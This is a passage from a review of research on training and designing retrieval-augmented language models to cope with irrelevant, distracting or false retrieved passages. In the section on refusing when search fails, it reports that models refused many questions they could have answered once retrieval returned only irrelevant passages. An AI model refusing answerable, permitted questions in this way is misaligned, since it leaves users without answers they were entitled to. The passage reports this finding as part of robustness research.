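For the larger model, training on distracting passages scores 6.8 points higher than training on reranked results when the retrieved passages lack the answer, and 1.4 points lower when they contain it. It is therefore better overall only when $r$, the share of questions whose retrieved passages contain the answer, is below about 0.83. A better retriever raises $r$, so installing one later could eliminate the benefit even if the model processes each passage exactly as before.

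The test was also limited because it used the same retriever and sources of distracting passages as the training. The accuracy measure scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so the results do not show how often the trained model guessed when it should have declined.

### Whether stronger models need special training

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, argue that elaborate training becomes less useful as models improve. They compared training methods using five ordinary search results per test question. The table gives average EM on four datasets:

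| Training | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| Passage with the answer, if found | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Top search result | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| Random choice among search results | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Result for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| Penalty on differences in loss between passages | 46.7 | 46.9 |

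The most elaborate methods had no advantage with Llama 3. With Llama 2, the penalty on differences in loss scored 5 points higher than training on the top result, though more than half of that lead came from one dataset. With Llama 3, it scored 2 points lower. RAAT scored 11.5 points higher than training on search results in Fang and colleagues' test, but in this comparison it scored 1 point lower with Llama 2 and 5 points lower with Llama 3. Its earlier success apparently depended on test passages that resembled its training passages.

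Simple training on a random choice of search results also transferred well. After training on HotpotQA, these models did about as well on three other datasets as models trained with the penalty. The random passages came from the question's own search results, and some contained the answer. With Llama 3, using truly irrelevant passages scored 3 points lower than using top results. The test used ordinary passages, so the comparison gives little evidence about highly distracting ones.

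In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random passages to a prompt could improve accuracy by up to about 35%, even without training. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect under the original conditions, which limited each output to 15 tokens and did not use the models' chat format. When they allowed 100 tokens and changed the prompts, the benefit weakened or disappeared, and several newer models showed no benefit. Cut-off and malformed answers had caused much of the original difference. A training method tested under similarly tight limits might appear to improve a model's reading when it mainly teaches the model to give short answers.

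*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models without special training, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It measured how often answers with retrieved passages were at least as good as answers without them, whether adding more passages made answers worse, and how much the order of the passages affected answers. Every model scored above 75% on all three measures.

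This is good evidence that many systems can work without robustness training, but they could still improve. A model that scored 75% on the first measure would still give a worse answer with retrieval than without it in a quarter of trials. If each model had always kept its best answer as the number of passages grew, accuracy would have risen by 8 points for GPT-5 and 15 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Robustness was also much lower on customer-support questions that require long answers.

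Robustness also depends on how a developer uses the model. Qwen and GPT models became less robust with their reasoning turned off or minimized, even on simple questions. Presenting the passages as the output of a search tool helped Claude models but could make Qwen and GPT models worse.

### False passages and the risk of rejecting new facts

False passages are harder to train on than irrelevant ones because the right target answer depends on facts outside the text. Longpre and colleagues substituted an answer in a passage and trained the model to give the substitute. Fang and colleagues made the same kind of substitution in a second passage but trained the model to give the original answer.

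If two otherwise similar passages give different years for a university's founding, the text may not show which year is right. A model can pass Fang and colleagues' test by relying on its memory or by detecting traces of the substitution, such as a name that does not fit the rest of the passage. After RAAT training, the model's internal representations of examples with false passages formed a distinct group, so it had learned to recognize these examples in some way.

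When facts change, a model can answer wrongly if it trusts its memory over the retrieved passages or sides with the majority of them. A recent article that correctly names a company's new chief executive will contradict the model's memory and perhaps several older passages. Training a model to resist every such contradiction could make retrieval less useful for recent events, one of the main reasons to use it. A fair test would include real outdated pages and real corrections as well as edited passages.

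Tu and colleagues found that false passages did the most damage to two untrained 3-billion-parameter models. Noisy passages were also harmful, and exact match (EM) fell below 40% of its original value when all five passages were noisy. They report that their two training tasks significantly improved robustness and outperformed existing methods. However, the training and test questions came from the same three datasets, and the retriever and kinds of bad passage were also the same.

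### Refusing when the search fails

Retrieval may make a cautious model refuse too often. Zhou and colleagues found that when all the retrieved passages were irrelevant, models refused many questions they could have answered correctly without retrieval.

Irrelevant passages also made the models' confidence less reliable. The researchers measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers to each question that matched the most common one. They evaluated it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where lower is better. On an English test set, the score was 0.127 without passages and 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages. It fell to 0.026 when the model received one good passage, even with nine irrelevant ones.

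Zhou and colleagues compared two ways to train refusal. R-tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer, made excessive refusal worse. Training with good and bad passages, using the targets in the earlier table, reduced it. But better refusal did not always improve accuracy or make the model's confidence more reliable. The researchers therefore added a separate step that uses the model's uncertainty to decide whether to answer with the passages, answer without them, or decline.

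*Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) criticizes earlier training methods for treating wholly irrelevant and partly relevant passages alike. A model should often ignore an irrelevant passage but extract the useful part of a partly relevant one. A model rewarded for ignoring bad passages may overlook a useful sentence, and one rewarded for extraction may answer from a passage that contains nothing useful.

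### Filtering passages and searching again

Developers can also try to keep bad passages away from the model. Reranking brings more relevant passages to the top, but Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages still near the top after reranking were more distracting. An irrelevant passage that both the retriever and the reranker rank highly is likely to resemble a real answer. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports that reranking can fail if distracting passages remain in the set, even when the relevant ones come first.

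A strict filter can discard useful evidence. Yoran and colleagues used a small model to check whether the retrieved text supported the generated answer. If it didn't, they returned the answer Llama 2 gave without retrieval. On 2WikiMQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, this raised F1 from 27.0 to 32.0 with random passages but lowered it from 56.0 to 39.9 with top Google results. Fine-tuning Llama 2 avoided most of this loss because the model could still use passages that supported an answer only indirectly.

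Other methods change how the model processes retrieved passages. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) places the passages inside the model's reasoning, where the model may be more likely to detect errors. This improved answers in almost all cases, and the model still used correct passages effectively. *ReFilter* (2026) filters evidence token by token inside the system and reports robustness to noisy retrieval in and out of domain.

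*MeMo* (2026) trains a separate memory model on the document collection, and the answering model queries it instead of reading the documents. Adding distracting documents to the collection raised the system's score by 0.55% on one benchmark and lowered it by 1.77% on another, while the scores of two retrieval systems changed much more. The drawback is that developers have to train the memory model on the collection.

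A system can also search repeatedly and keep track of which passages failed to help. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) reports only small drops in F1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA when about 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents were irrelevant. But the researchers chose those documents at random, and Fang and colleagues had found that random passages do less harm than unhelpful passages on the question's subject.

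More searching can make a system worse at recognizing that a question has no answer. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tested search agents on multi-step questions that they should refuse to answer. Search turned correct refusals into failures more often than it turned failures into correct refusals. When agents with search refused, they identified the right reason in 84.7% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the model. Their main difficulty was committing to a refusal instead of giving an answer or continuing to search.
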